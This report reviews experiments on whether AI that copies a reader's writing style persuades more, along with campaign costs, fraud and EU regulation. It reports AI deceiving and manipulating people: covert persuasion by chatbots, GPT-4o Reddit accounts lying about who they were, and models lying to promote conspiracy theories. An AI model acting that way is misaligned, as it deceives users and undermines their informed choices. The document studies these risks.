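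In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways: a generic message, a message customised to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or questions designed to lead the person to reconsider.

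Most versions moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, though the questioning approach did not work reliably on immigration. The customised message had about the same effect as the generic one, although the researchers had predicted it would do better.

They also checked how customising had changed the messages. When they mapped the full texts by meaning, the generic and customised messages formed separate clusters, but the clusters largely overlapped when they mapped one-sentence summaries of the arguments instead. GPT-4 had therefore presented much the same case differently, which makes this experiment more relevant to style than most in this field. But a one-sentence summary leaves out most of the supporting reasons, so the messages may have differed in content more than this check could detect.

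Argyle and colleagues say their experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. That is small in absolute terms, but it is a third to three-fifths of the size of the effects they found. A customised message could therefore have been a quarter more persuasive than the generic one without their detecting it. Their result rules out a dramatic advantage, but not a smaller one that might matter in a close election.

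### Donation appeals with right and wrong profiles

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, used all three kinds of message needed to separate *m* from *h* and measured behaviour. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each person read six short social media posts for cancer research charities. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

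Two of the posts were generic. Two were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. The other two were tailored to somebody with the opposite profile, so an older, religious, right-wing man would read a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-wing woman. GPT-4.5 wrote one post of each kind and a human writer wrote the other.

In the first experiment, posts tailored to the right profile did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, while posts tailored to the wrong profile raised less. In the second, posts tailored to the right profile received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts tailored to the wrong profile. The gain of 0.12 standard deviations over generic posts was significant. The two experiments used the same AI posts but different human writers. In the second, 164 ordinary Americans wrote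 for people like themselves and competed for a prize, which may have helped their personalised posts.

A gain of 2.6% of ten cents is about a quarter of a cent. Six charities were competing for the same small budget, so any gain for one reduced what was left for the others. The experiment therefore shows that personalising a post can draw money away from competing charities, but doesn't show that it makes people more generous overall. Having AI write the post raised its share from 10.5% to 13.3%, about as much as personalising it did.

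Ratings and donations led to different conclusions. In the second experiment, people rated the AI's personalised posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its generic posts 4.94, and its posts tailored to the wrong profile 4.55. Personalised posts therefore rated no higher than generic ones, but if Caffier and colleagues had left out the generic posts, they would have found a clear advantage for personalised AI writing.

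### Personal data in conversations

An AI can adapt to what a person says in conversation, but it may be more persuasive if it already knows something about them. Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in debates. According to Meguellati and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater in roughly two-thirds of trials when given demographic facts about its opponents.

That figure compares a personalised AI with a person, so it doesn't measure the value of the facts alone. GPT-4 may argue better than most people whoever it is talking to, as when it beat the political consultants without playing a role. To find what the facts add, we need to compare the same AI with and without them.

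Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made that comparison in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. They tried three ways of personalising the conversations:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and the person's own explanation of it, in the model's instructions.
- They trained models on past conversations labelled with such opinions and explanations, plus nine facts such as age, gender and party.
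- They used the same information to train a second model, which picked the reply most likely to persuade that person from several candidates.

On average, personalising moved people a further 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalising added more than one point in any experiment. Models given only a basic instruction to be persuasive moved people 8.3 points, so personalising added about a twentieth to that. Telling the models to emphasise facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

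The estimate is precise enough to show that personalising has a real but small effect. It also fits the result from Argyle and colleagues, whose experiments were too small to detect a gain of 0.43 points. But it may understate what tailoring can do, because the comparison AI could also respond to each person's objections during conversations that averaged seven turns. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding information collected beforehand to what people reveal as they talk.

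A single message has no such opportunity, so information about the reader might help more there. However, tailored single messages had no clear advantage in the experiments on immigration and schools.

### Why the sizes differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from which message they compare the matched one with. Several studies allow both comparisons, and the table shows the benefit of the matched message in each. For the party experiment, it averages the messages for and against a position.

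| Evidence | Compared with a wrongly matched message | Compared with a generic message |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of motives (correlation) | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Charity advert, moderate liberals (standard deviations) | 1.12 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 imitating a party (points out of 100) | about 1.1 | about 0 |
| AI donation posts, second experiment (rating out of 7) | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| All donation posts, second experiment (% of bonus) | 2.7 | 2.6 |

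In the last row, posts written for the wrong profile did no worse than generic ones, so nearly all of the difference was a real gain from matching. The other rows show a smaller benefit over a generic message, and in three of them it almost disappears. The benefit also depends on how good the generic message is. Many experiments in the meta-analysis date from before language models, when the generic version may have been a plain leaflet. A generic message from GPT-4 is harder to beat because it contains good reasons in clear prose.

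The results also depend on what the researchers measured. The most consistent successes, with iPhones and smartwatches, came from asking people to choose between two adverts on one scale, where even a slight preference changes the answer. Xu and colleagues also asked which message made people feel more positive about the topic, but this measures people's own impression of having changed. The political experiments that measured changes in opinion found much smaller benefits. The meta-analysis shows that tailoring can affect attitudes and behaviour as well as ratings, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the difference in results.

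There is little sign that better information about the reader accounts for the differences, though it should help. In the meta-analysis, matching worked slightly better when researchers measured a person's motives than when they inferred them from something like nationality (0.17 compared with 0.14), but the gap was not significant. In the British conversations, tailoring added less than half a point, even though it used some of the richest information, including people's explanations in their own words.

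Those explanations were also samples of each person's writing, so a model that read them could have picked up the person's style as well as their reasons, though nobody told it to copy the style. The 0.43 points therefore include any benefit from adapting the reasons, evidence and tone together. Style alone probably contributed less, unless tailoring the reasons reduced persuasion and tailoring the wording offset that loss.

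## When does matching backfire?

Style matching can fail harmlessly, as it seems to have done with the teenagers' lunches, or backfire by making a message less persuasive than plain wording. Language expectancy theory suggests that it might backfire because a style that is natural for the listener may seem wrong coming from an AI, a company or a health agency.

### What people expect an AI to sound like

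People tend to associate AI with polite, formal writing. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants read real Reddit discussions and AI imitations, and failed to identify the real one in 39% of cases. Many commented that the AI discussions were too polite and formal, with no slang or swearing.

They also seem to want an AI to keep some of that formality. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six dialects compared pairs of chatbot replies, 100 per dialect. One reply used the dialect as a person chatting to the AI would, and the other was a version designed for the AI's side of the conversation. The speakers were asked which was closer to how an AI should respond in their dialect, and they chose the version designed for an AI in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the dialect. They called the other version too informal or too colloquial.

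The speakers thought the replies most like their own writing were unsuitable for an AI. This is unusually direct evidence that wording can resemble a person's own without being what they expect from an AI. But the speakers were judging appropriateness, and a reply can seem inappropriate and still persuade.

### Chatbots that use dialect and slang

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's dialect affects what people do as well as what they think of it. They recruited 498 Black Americans who use African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who use queer slang. Each person watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An AI offered to help with each question, using standard American English for one video and the participant's dialect or slang for the other. Participants could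 accept the AI's answer or work out their own.

The AI's messages sounded friendly and moderately confident but did not reveal the answer, so participants could not judge whether the answer was plausible. GPT-4 wrote the messages in dialect and slang, and the researchers kept only those that at least four out of five people recognised as the intended variety.

The table shows which version did better on each measure, with the size of the difference in standard deviations.

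| Measure | Speakers of African American English | Users of queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the AI's answers | Standard English (0.12) | No significant difference (0.08) |
| Trust | Standard English (0.19) | No significant difference (0.03) |
| Satisfaction | Standard English (0.20) | No significant difference (0.07) |
| Low frustration | Standard English (0.21) | Standard English (0.25) |
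| Feeling of contact with someone | No significant difference (0.05) | Slang (0.23) |
| Choice between the two | Standard English (0.44) | No significant difference (0.01) |

African American English therefore backfired, though its effect on behaviour was small. Queer slang made the AI seem more like a companion but also more frustrating. These figures cover only the four in five participants who recognised the dialect or slang, so they show what happens when people notice the imitation.

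Participants' comments suggest several reasons for the backfire. One speaker of African American English said the standard version "sounds normal and like an actual AI". Another disliked an AI using the dialect, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". Some queer participants enjoyed the slang, and one liked being called "diva", but others said nobody uses so much of it. The researchers had told GPT-4 to imitate queer celebrities such as RuPaul, which may be why the slang seemed exaggerated.

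Slang can also be out of date. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) asked middle-school pupils to spot AI players in a group. One pupil, who had not heard anyone say "fam" in about three years, recognised some of the AI players by the phrase "hey fam".

We can't tell from the experiment by Basoah and colleagues whether people objected to the speaker or to the wording. Researchers could test this by showing the same messages to two groups, telling one that an AI wrote them and the other that a Black person did. If only the first group disliked the messages, the objection would be to the speaker. The experiment also matched the language to a group's way of speaking, not to each person's own writing, so a chatbot that copied an individual might do better.

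### Companies that sound like friends

What people expect of a company depends partly on how well they know it. Gretry, Horváth and colleagues (2017), in *Don't pretend to be my friend!*, found that an informal style on social media could raise trust in a brand consumers knew and lower it in one they didn't, because consumers thought informality was appropriate only from a familiar brand.

In *Too Informal?*, Liebrecht, Sander and van Hooijdonk (2021) looked for the same pattern with chatbots. Their 122 participants did three customer service tasks, such as ordering furniture, with a chatbot for either a well-known brand or an invented one. The informal version used emoticons, capital letters and exclamations like "woohoo". It raised participants' sense of human contact by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, but had no significant overall effect on their attitudes to the brand or their ratings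 of the interaction.

Liebrecht and colleagues concluded that people did not find the informal chatbot inappropriate, whether or not they knew the brand. But their statistical model implies that informality lowered appropriateness ratings by about 0.55 points for the invented brand and 0.08 for the familiar one. This difference matches the pattern Gretry's team found, though Liebrecht's experiment was too small to tell whether it was due to chance. The experiment also took place in late 2019, when people had less experience with chatbots and perhaps weaker expectations of them.

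Matching a customer's language can help a company if it seems considerate. Jakic, Wagner and Meyer (2017) tested this in *The impact of language style accommodation during social media interactions*, with 427 people in the main experiment. Whether a brand adapted to its customers' language affected trust through how much effort and goodwill customers saw in the exchange. A chatbot can adapt to everyone without effort, so customers who know they are talking to software may give it less credit. This is an inference, because the experiment studied brands' conversations on social media and did not test how customers judge an AI's effort.

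### Recognising the tactic

Persuasion knowledge is what people know about how others try to influence them. The consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued in 1994 that people reinterpret a message when they recognise the tactic behind it. Suppose a bank texts a student, "hey bestie, need an overdraft?" The student may find this funny at first, then distrust the offer because of its friendly tone after realising that the bank is imitating students to sell them debt.

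Suspicion about motives is different from an expectancy violation. Wording can surprise people without making them suspicious, and people can discount a tactic they fully expect, such as a car salesman's flattery. A bank that always writes like a student would stop surprising its customers, but they might still distrust its motives.

Rapezzi (2024), in *Brand Language in the Social Media Marketplace*, found that internet slang can make a message more enjoyable but also make it seem more suspicious. Across more than 18,000 tweets from 26 major brands, user engagement rose with the amount of slang up to a point, then fell. For a 38-word post, that point was about 2.5 to 3 items of slang, which could be emojis, abbreviations, catchphrases or writing in lowercase.

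Posts with more slang might also differ in other ways, so Rapezzi ran experiments that varied the amount of slang directly. People's ratings of the messages followed the same curve. Slang made a message seem more playful, but a lot of it made people think the brand was trying to manipulate them. Heavy slang lowered ratings less for brands that people trusted or thought cool, and for posts that weren't promoting anything.

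The chatty text about meat from the start of this report would probably be past the turning point. It has 15 words and at least two items of slang, "tmrw" and the lack of capitals, which is equivalent to about five in a 38-word post, not counting "wayyy". The turning point may differ between a text message to a teenager and a brand's tweet, because Rapezzi studied general internet slang and did not match it to each reader's own. Engagement is also a poor measure of persuasion, since people sometimes reply to a post to make fun of it.

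### Experts who sound enthusiastic

The nearest evidence on official speakers comes from a study of scientists who write with enthusiasm. In *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, König and Jucks (2019) showed 270 German students a health forum where a woman asked about brain scanning. Depending on the version, the man who replied said he worked for a university or for an industry lobby, and his answer was neutral or full of remarks such as "I think the topic is fascinating!"

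Enthusiasm lowered the credibility of the information from 5.11 to 4.48 out of 7 and raised ratings of how manipulative the man seemed from 2.70 to 3.85. It also lowered ratings of the scientist's integrity from 4.79 to 4.28, but left the lobbyist's almost unchanged (4.54 and 4.55).

Language expectancy theory predicts the opposite, because under the theory credible speakers have more freedom in how they speak. König and Jucks suggest that people expect scientists to be detached and lobbyists to be enthusiastic. That would fit the theory's idea that expectations depend on the speaker, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and had not measured what readers expected. The experiment was also a weak test of the theory's prediction, since readers found the scientist's information hardly more credible than the lobbyist's (4.83 and 4.75).

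Their next experiment casts doubt on the extra penalty for scientists. König and Jucks (2020), in *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, had 242 students read a forum post about a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. One version praised a study of the drug with words like "magnificent" and "brilliantly". The praise lowered credibility from 3.75 to 3.24 and made the post's author seem more manipulative, but the effects were about the same whether the author was a scientist or a lobbyist.

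However, the praise did not make readers less likely to agree that the drug works. Their average agreement was 3.95 after the glowing version and 3.80 after the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If praise reduced agreement at all, it was probably by no more than about 0.2 points. Readers were more suspicious of the author but about as willing to accept the conclusion, perhaps because most had little other information about the drug.

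The two experiments suggest that if a health agency sounds excitable to match a reader's style, readers might find it less credible. But neither experiment tested style matching, and some of the enthusiastic phrases added claims as well as enthusiasm, such as that a study's statistical analysis was "first-class".

### Is a subtle match safer?

A designer could try to avoid suspicion by matching only features that readers rarely notice, such as function words. Brandt and Wang did this with their companion chatbot, and users still rated it lower than the version with fixed instructions. Brandt and Wang compare the result to overaccommodation, which is adapting to listeners more than they need or want, as when a nurse uses baby talk with an elderly patient.

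Language models may already match their users too much. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that the model adapted to users more than they adapted to it. Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other. Telling such a model to match its user may make the problem worse.

A subtle match is also probably too weak to persuade. Changing one category of language at a time had no clear benefit in the Dutch study based on WhatsApp conversations. Slang and dialect are more visible signs of belonging to the listener's group, but they also make it easier to notice when the speaker doesn't belong or is trying too hard.

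When style matching backfires, an obvious match probably does more harm than a subtle one. Rapezzi's results support this, since a little slang helped and a lot did not. But to be confident about style matching itself, we would need an experiment that imitated the same readers' style both subtly and obviously.

Brandt and Wang recommend letting users see and control how a chatbot adapts, but their evidence concerns the chatbot's avatar, not its language. Users who designed the avatar felt more rapport with the chatbot than users who picked one from a gallery (3.96 vs. 3.53 out of 5). Neither group felt significantly more rapport than users whose chatbot had no avatar, so the benefit of control is uncertain.

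### Adaptation that people don't know about

Hidden adaptation doesn't always backfire. *Sensed but Not Told*, published in November 2026, reports an experiment in which 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets and talked to GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they held. The AI argued against those opinions in four conversations. In two of these, it received the person's heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

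In the first two conversations, participants did not know that the AI could use these signals. They rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had them and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the AI's position when it had the signals (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

The experimenter told participants about the sensing before the third conversation. The gap in persuasiveness ratings then shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33 and was no longer statistically significant. How far opinions moved did not clearly change. Persuasion knowledge could explain this if learning about the tactic made people judge the AI more harshly without making its arguments less effective. However, everyone learned about the sensing at the same point, so fatigue or having already held two debates could also explain the lower ratings. One participant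 said that even after being told, they found it hard to tell what the AI was doing with the signals.

The experiment doesn't show that the measurements themselves helped. The AI received them together with the instructions to adapt, and it also became more assertive. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark when it had the measurements, compared with 92% without them. A fairer comparison would give the AI the same instructions but another person's measurements, like the swap between Anna and Ben. The AI was responding to people's bodies, not copying their language, so the result is better evidence about undisclosed adaptation than about style matching.

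### Why sounding like an AI can help

People's expectations of AI can also make it more persuasive. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments, conducted with S. Jung, in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model argued against each participant's initial view, but some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

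Tomaino and Jung found in pilot studies that people consider AI harder to persuade than a person. Many thought AI had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in arguing with it and became more open to its side.

These experiments varied who people thought was speaking, while a model wrote the replies under the same instructions. This makes them good evidence that what people expect of a speaker can affect persuasion, though they used everyday questions on which people may not have had strong views.

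Matching could also backfire if an AI writes so much like its user that it seems to have opinions and feelings. The user may then start arguing with it as they would with a person, and the AI would lose some of the advantage that Tomaino describes. An experiment could test this by telling all participants that they are talking to an AI, varying how closely it matches their style, and counting how often they argue back.

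### Conditions that make a backfire more likely

The evidence for these conditions varies widely. In the table, "tested" means an experiment varied the condition or compared it with an alternative, even if it did not match messages to each reader's own style.

| Matching is more likely to hurt when... | Status |
|---|---|
| an AI uses a minority dialect and the listener notices | Tested for African American English, with a small effect on reliance; results for queer slang were mixed |
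| the message contains a lot of slang | Tested for brands, on ratings of messages |
| the sender is a company the listener doesn't know | Tested for brands on social media; unclear for chatbots |
| the matched style is too enthusiastic for a source of health information | Tested for credibility; no sign of reduced agreement |
| the slang is out of date or exaggerated | Inferred from participants' comments |
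| the style keeps changing during a conversation | Inferred from the companion chatbot's lower ratings |
| the listener learns that the system was secretly adapting | Suggested by lower ratings, but mixed up with the order of conversations |
| the match makes an AI seem like a person worth arguing with | Inferred from experiments on what people believe about their partner |

These conditions don't guarantee a backfire. In the Rotterdam lunch trial, teenagers received health advice in an imitation of their own informal style, without any clear harm. The imitation may have been too mild to seem like a tactic, or copying each teenager individually may have avoided a stereotype of how teenagers write. Counting the slang in each message and comparing it with the reader's response would help distinguish these explanations.

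## What follows for personalised persuasion by AI systems?

Style matching can be worth trying even without a proven effect if it requires little extra data or storage. An assistant that someone uses every day already holds far more of that person's writing than the half-hour of game chat collected from each teenager in the Rotterdam study. A million style vectors like those Zhang and colleagues built would take up about 10 gigabytes and fit on a phone.

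Rewriting a message to match each person's style is cheap too. Suppose a language model costs $2 for every million words it reads and $10 for every million it writes. If a campaign wanted a 50-word text rewritten for a million people, using 500 words of each person's writing as a sample, the model would read 500 million words and write 50 million, for a total of $1,500.

### How small effects could add up

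Now suppose that a matched text makes people half a percentage point more likely to do what the campaign asks than a good generic text would. This gain is an assumption. No experiment has shown that style matching produces it. Across a million recipients, the sum is:

1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000 extra people

Rewriting would cost 30 cents for each of them. If they were voters who switched from the rival candidate, the gap between the two candidates would change by 10,000 votes, which is enough to decide some elections.

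Persuading voters normally costs much more. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the price of reaching people. At $48 each, $1,500 would persuade 31 voters. Style matching would therefore be worth its cost if it persuaded just over 0.003 percentage points more voters. Campaigns could sensibly adopt it even if they expected almost no effect, so its popularity would not be evidence that it works.

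They would also struggle to find out whether it works. If half of the people who receive the generic text do what it asks, an experimenter would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-percentage-point gain. That is hundreds of times as many as took part in the lunch trial. Existing studies can't rule out the assumed gain or a loss of the same size, which would mean 5,000 fewer people doing what the campaign asks.

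Another worry is that every recipient sees a different text. Journalists can check a poster that everyone sees, but not a million private messages. This matters less if only the style varies, because every version makes the same claims. But language models sometimes change the meaning when they rewrite, so a few thousand voters might receive a promise that the candidate never made. Varied wording could also hide a coordinated campaign, because accounts that post the same sentence are easier to connect than accounts that each post it in a different style. Hiding the campaign would help the sender even if the style persuaded nobody.

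### Does persuasion in experiments carry over to real life?

The calculation assumes that a million people read the text. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that making a text persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Participants in experiments, by contrast, have agreed to give their attention, usually for money.

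Some US campaigns met this problem when they used AI to text voters in the November 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS that the campaign wanted people to "feel seen and listened to", which is one way style matching is supposed to persuade. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign's report that only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to its chatbots, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Among a million voters, that would mean 17,000 replies and at most 3,400 long conversations. If the assumed half-point gain applied only to people who replied, it would add 85 people instead of 5,000.

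Tadepalli found no sign of AI persuasion in the election results either. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, with about 90% of it coming from Republicans. Yet Republicans lost badly, and polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign influence operations have also done poorly. None of the five that OpenAI described in its first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

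The election results are weak evidence. Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a half-point effect. An advert made with AI is also very different from a conversation with an AI. The influence operations are stronger evidence, because their organisers had strong reasons to succeed, but that first report dates from 2024 and concerned much weaker models.

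A field experiment offers better evidence of the gap. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against users' existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. The eight weeks of covert argument shifted views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single conversation shifted them by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through a debate.

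A shift of 1 point would still be large if it applied to everyone who uses a popular assistant, so this result doesn't refute the argument from scale, but it suggests that little of the total could come from style. In the British conversations, information about the person increased the effect of a basic persuasive chatbot by about a twentieth. If style matching increased the quiet chatbot's effect by the same proportion, the gain would be 0.05 percentage points, or 500 people in a million. That is a tenth of the gain assumed above, and probably an overestimate, since the information in the British study could improve the chatbot's reasons as well as its wording.

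Defenders of the laboratory results reply that experiments can also understate what AI can do. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments like those posted on the forum ChangeMyView. When OpenAI paid contractors to rate its arguments, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly let it post on the forum itself, it seems to have reached the 98th. Some of its accounts lied about who they were, and one claimed to be a rape victim. An ethics board would not normally allow such deception in an experiment, but a dishonest campaign could use it.

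The Reddit result shows that AI can persuade people outside a laboratory. But people who post on ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, so the result doesn't show that AI can get the attention of people who haven't. Linch accepts that AI persuasion has so far had small effects on the world, and gives this more weight than the experiments. Linch also thinks Hackenburg and colleagues overstated their fundraising result, since the donations were fractions of a pound.

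Campaigns are also still learning, so one election can show that AI texting did not work well in 2026, but not that it never will. This argument applies to AI persuasion in general, though, and gives no particular reason to expect more from style matching.

### Keeping someone in a long relationship

Getting people's attention is less of an obstacle for an assistant they have already chosen to use. The assistant's style might keep them using it without making any single argument more convincing.

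An experiment that measures attitudes after one conversation could miss an effect of style, because style might also change how many people keep using an assistant. In an invented example, an assistant that favours one policy without saying so has a million new users. Half of them are still using it a year later, and it persuades one in a hundred of those who stay, or 5,000 people. If a more agreeable style raised the share who stay from 50% to 55%, the assistant would persuade 5,500 people, even though its arguments were no better.

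It is unclear whether matching keeps people engaged. Teenagers in the lunch trial grew to like the source of the matched messages in the second week, but users of Brandt and Wang's companion chatbot were less satisfied when it kept adapting to them. The alcohol recovery trial should be more informative because it will measure engagement over several months.

A long relationship can also harm someone whose opinions never change. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) gives the example of a companion app that imitates human speech and emotion until its users depend on it. It notes that such psychological harm may build up slowly and not be obvious at first. A style that feels like a close friend's could contribute to this dependence, but so could constant availability, flattery or a good memory, none of which requires copying how the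 user writes.

### Imitating someone the victim knows

Fraud is the other case in which style may matter without changing attitudes. Suppose Anna receives a message that seems to come from her sister, who says she has lost her purse and needs money today. The fraudster has copied the sister's style, which may be very different from Anna's, so the message works by impersonation rather than by matching Anna's style.

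In style matching, the reader usually knows who the sender is and the wording is meant to make that sender more persuasive, whereas in impersonation the wording is false evidence of who the sender is. Anna doesn't need to find the message well argued or like its style, because she already trusts her sister and wants to help her. The fraudster only has to avoid wording that Anna wouldn't expect from her sister.

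The disappointing results for style matching don't show that the risk of fraud is low, because none of those experiments tested whether readers would mistake an imitation for a message from someone they knew. A fraudster can also profit from a handful of victims who each lose a lot, without needing a small shift among a million people.

It is hard to judge how good the imitations are. The authorship program that Wang and colleagues used accepted nearly all of GPT-4o's imitation emails, but it also accepted most of those written without any writing samples, so its acceptance is weak evidence of a good imitation. Anna may notice a wrong nickname that the program would miss, or she may be too worried to notice anything. Either way, a sensible precaution is to ring her sister on the number she already has. A familiar writing style used to be modest evidence of who sent a message, and people should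 now give it less weight.

### Would European law reach style matching?

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only when four conditions are all met. The same test would apply to a campaign that uses AI to rewrite its text for a million voters.

1. *Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.* The campaign does.
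2. *The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.* This is arguable. The guidelines define subliminal techniques as ones that can influence people without their being aware of it, and readers rarely notice function words. But the examples in the guidelines are things like images that flash by too fast to see.
3. *The technique substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so changes what they do.* The campaign would almost certainly not meet this condition. The guidelines exclude minor influence, and voters can still read and reject the same reasons.
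4. *The result is, or is likely to be, significant harm.* This depends on what the message asks people to do. A vote for one candidate instead of another would not normally count.

The guidelines also implicitly address the argument from scale. The number of people affected can make a harm more significant, but the effect on each individual must also be significant, so a regulator could not reach the threshold by adding up tiny effects on a million people.

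Style matching could still form part of a banned practice. The guidelines' examples include a system that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages and influences people to the point of significant harm, and a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a friend or relative and carry out a scam. In both, the ban applies because of the harm, and the style is incidental. The ban doesn't require anyone to have intended the manipulation, so it could cover a model that picked up the technique in training. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ordinary persuasion remains legal, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives personalised recommendations from transparent algorithms as an example.

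Disclosure rules cover more systems but impose lighter duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), providers must also mark AI output so that software can detect it, and organisations that publish deepfakes or certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest must disclose this. Under these rules, the provider of a style-matching chatbot would have to make sure users know it is an AI, but would not have to tell them that it copies their style.

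Knowing that the persuader is an AI makes little difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this on 1,500 British adults in the week before Article 50 took effect. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
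| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because people already knew they had talked to an AI. At least 98% of every group knew, including those who saw no label. The longer notice roughly halved the effect, but it revealed several things at once, including that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, which alone may have put people off. The experiment did not test a notice such as "this message copies your way of writing in order to persuade you", which might also reduce the effect or might make no difference.

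EU rules on political advertising come closer to requiring such a notice. Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisers to label their adverts and name the sponsor. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, advertisers that use personal data to target people must also disclose the main criteria and the logic behind them. This rule would probably apply if a campaign used samples of each voter's writing to tailor an online political advert. It would not apply to a persuasive chatbot, because the regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots.

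Data protection law may be the bigger obstacle in practice. A profile of how a named person writes is almost certainly personal data, so a company in the EU needs a legal basis to build one, even if the profile has little effect on persuasion.

### What the AI companies have committed to

Leading AI companies publish frameworks for their models' most dangerous capabilities, and they disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, but dropped it from the April 2025 version. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating influence operations.

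Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no such threshold. It acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said the capability was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic deals with manipulation mainly through its rules for users and its instructions to the model. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model not to manipulate people, and treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would be uncomfortable disclosing.

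None of the versions described here mentions style matching as a danger in itself, though the companies revise these documents often and later versions may differ. DeepMind's threshold would require a far larger effect than any experiment on style has found. OpenAI's restriction would apply to the campaign with a million texts because it is a campaign, whatever its style. Anthropic's disclosure test comes closest to covering style matching. A model might well be unwilling to disclose that it copied a user's slang to make an argument easier to accept, but it would have no reason to hide why it answered "lol" with "LOL".

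Companies can probably prevent more harm by restricting what their models claim than by restricting how they phrase it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory substantially. Models told to give only accurate information were much worse at this, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Neither safeguard involved the style of the replies.

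### Training people to resist

Another approach is to prepare the people whom AI systems might try to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built an online exercise, lasting about 15 minutes, in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and choose between replies according to what earns a reward. In doing so, they see how a model comes to use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

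The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the exercise or to a video about the history of AI. Each person then met one of three AI persuaders. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular reason, and one recommended hotels while favouring certain "featured" ones. People who had done the exercise had 42% lower odds of giving in.

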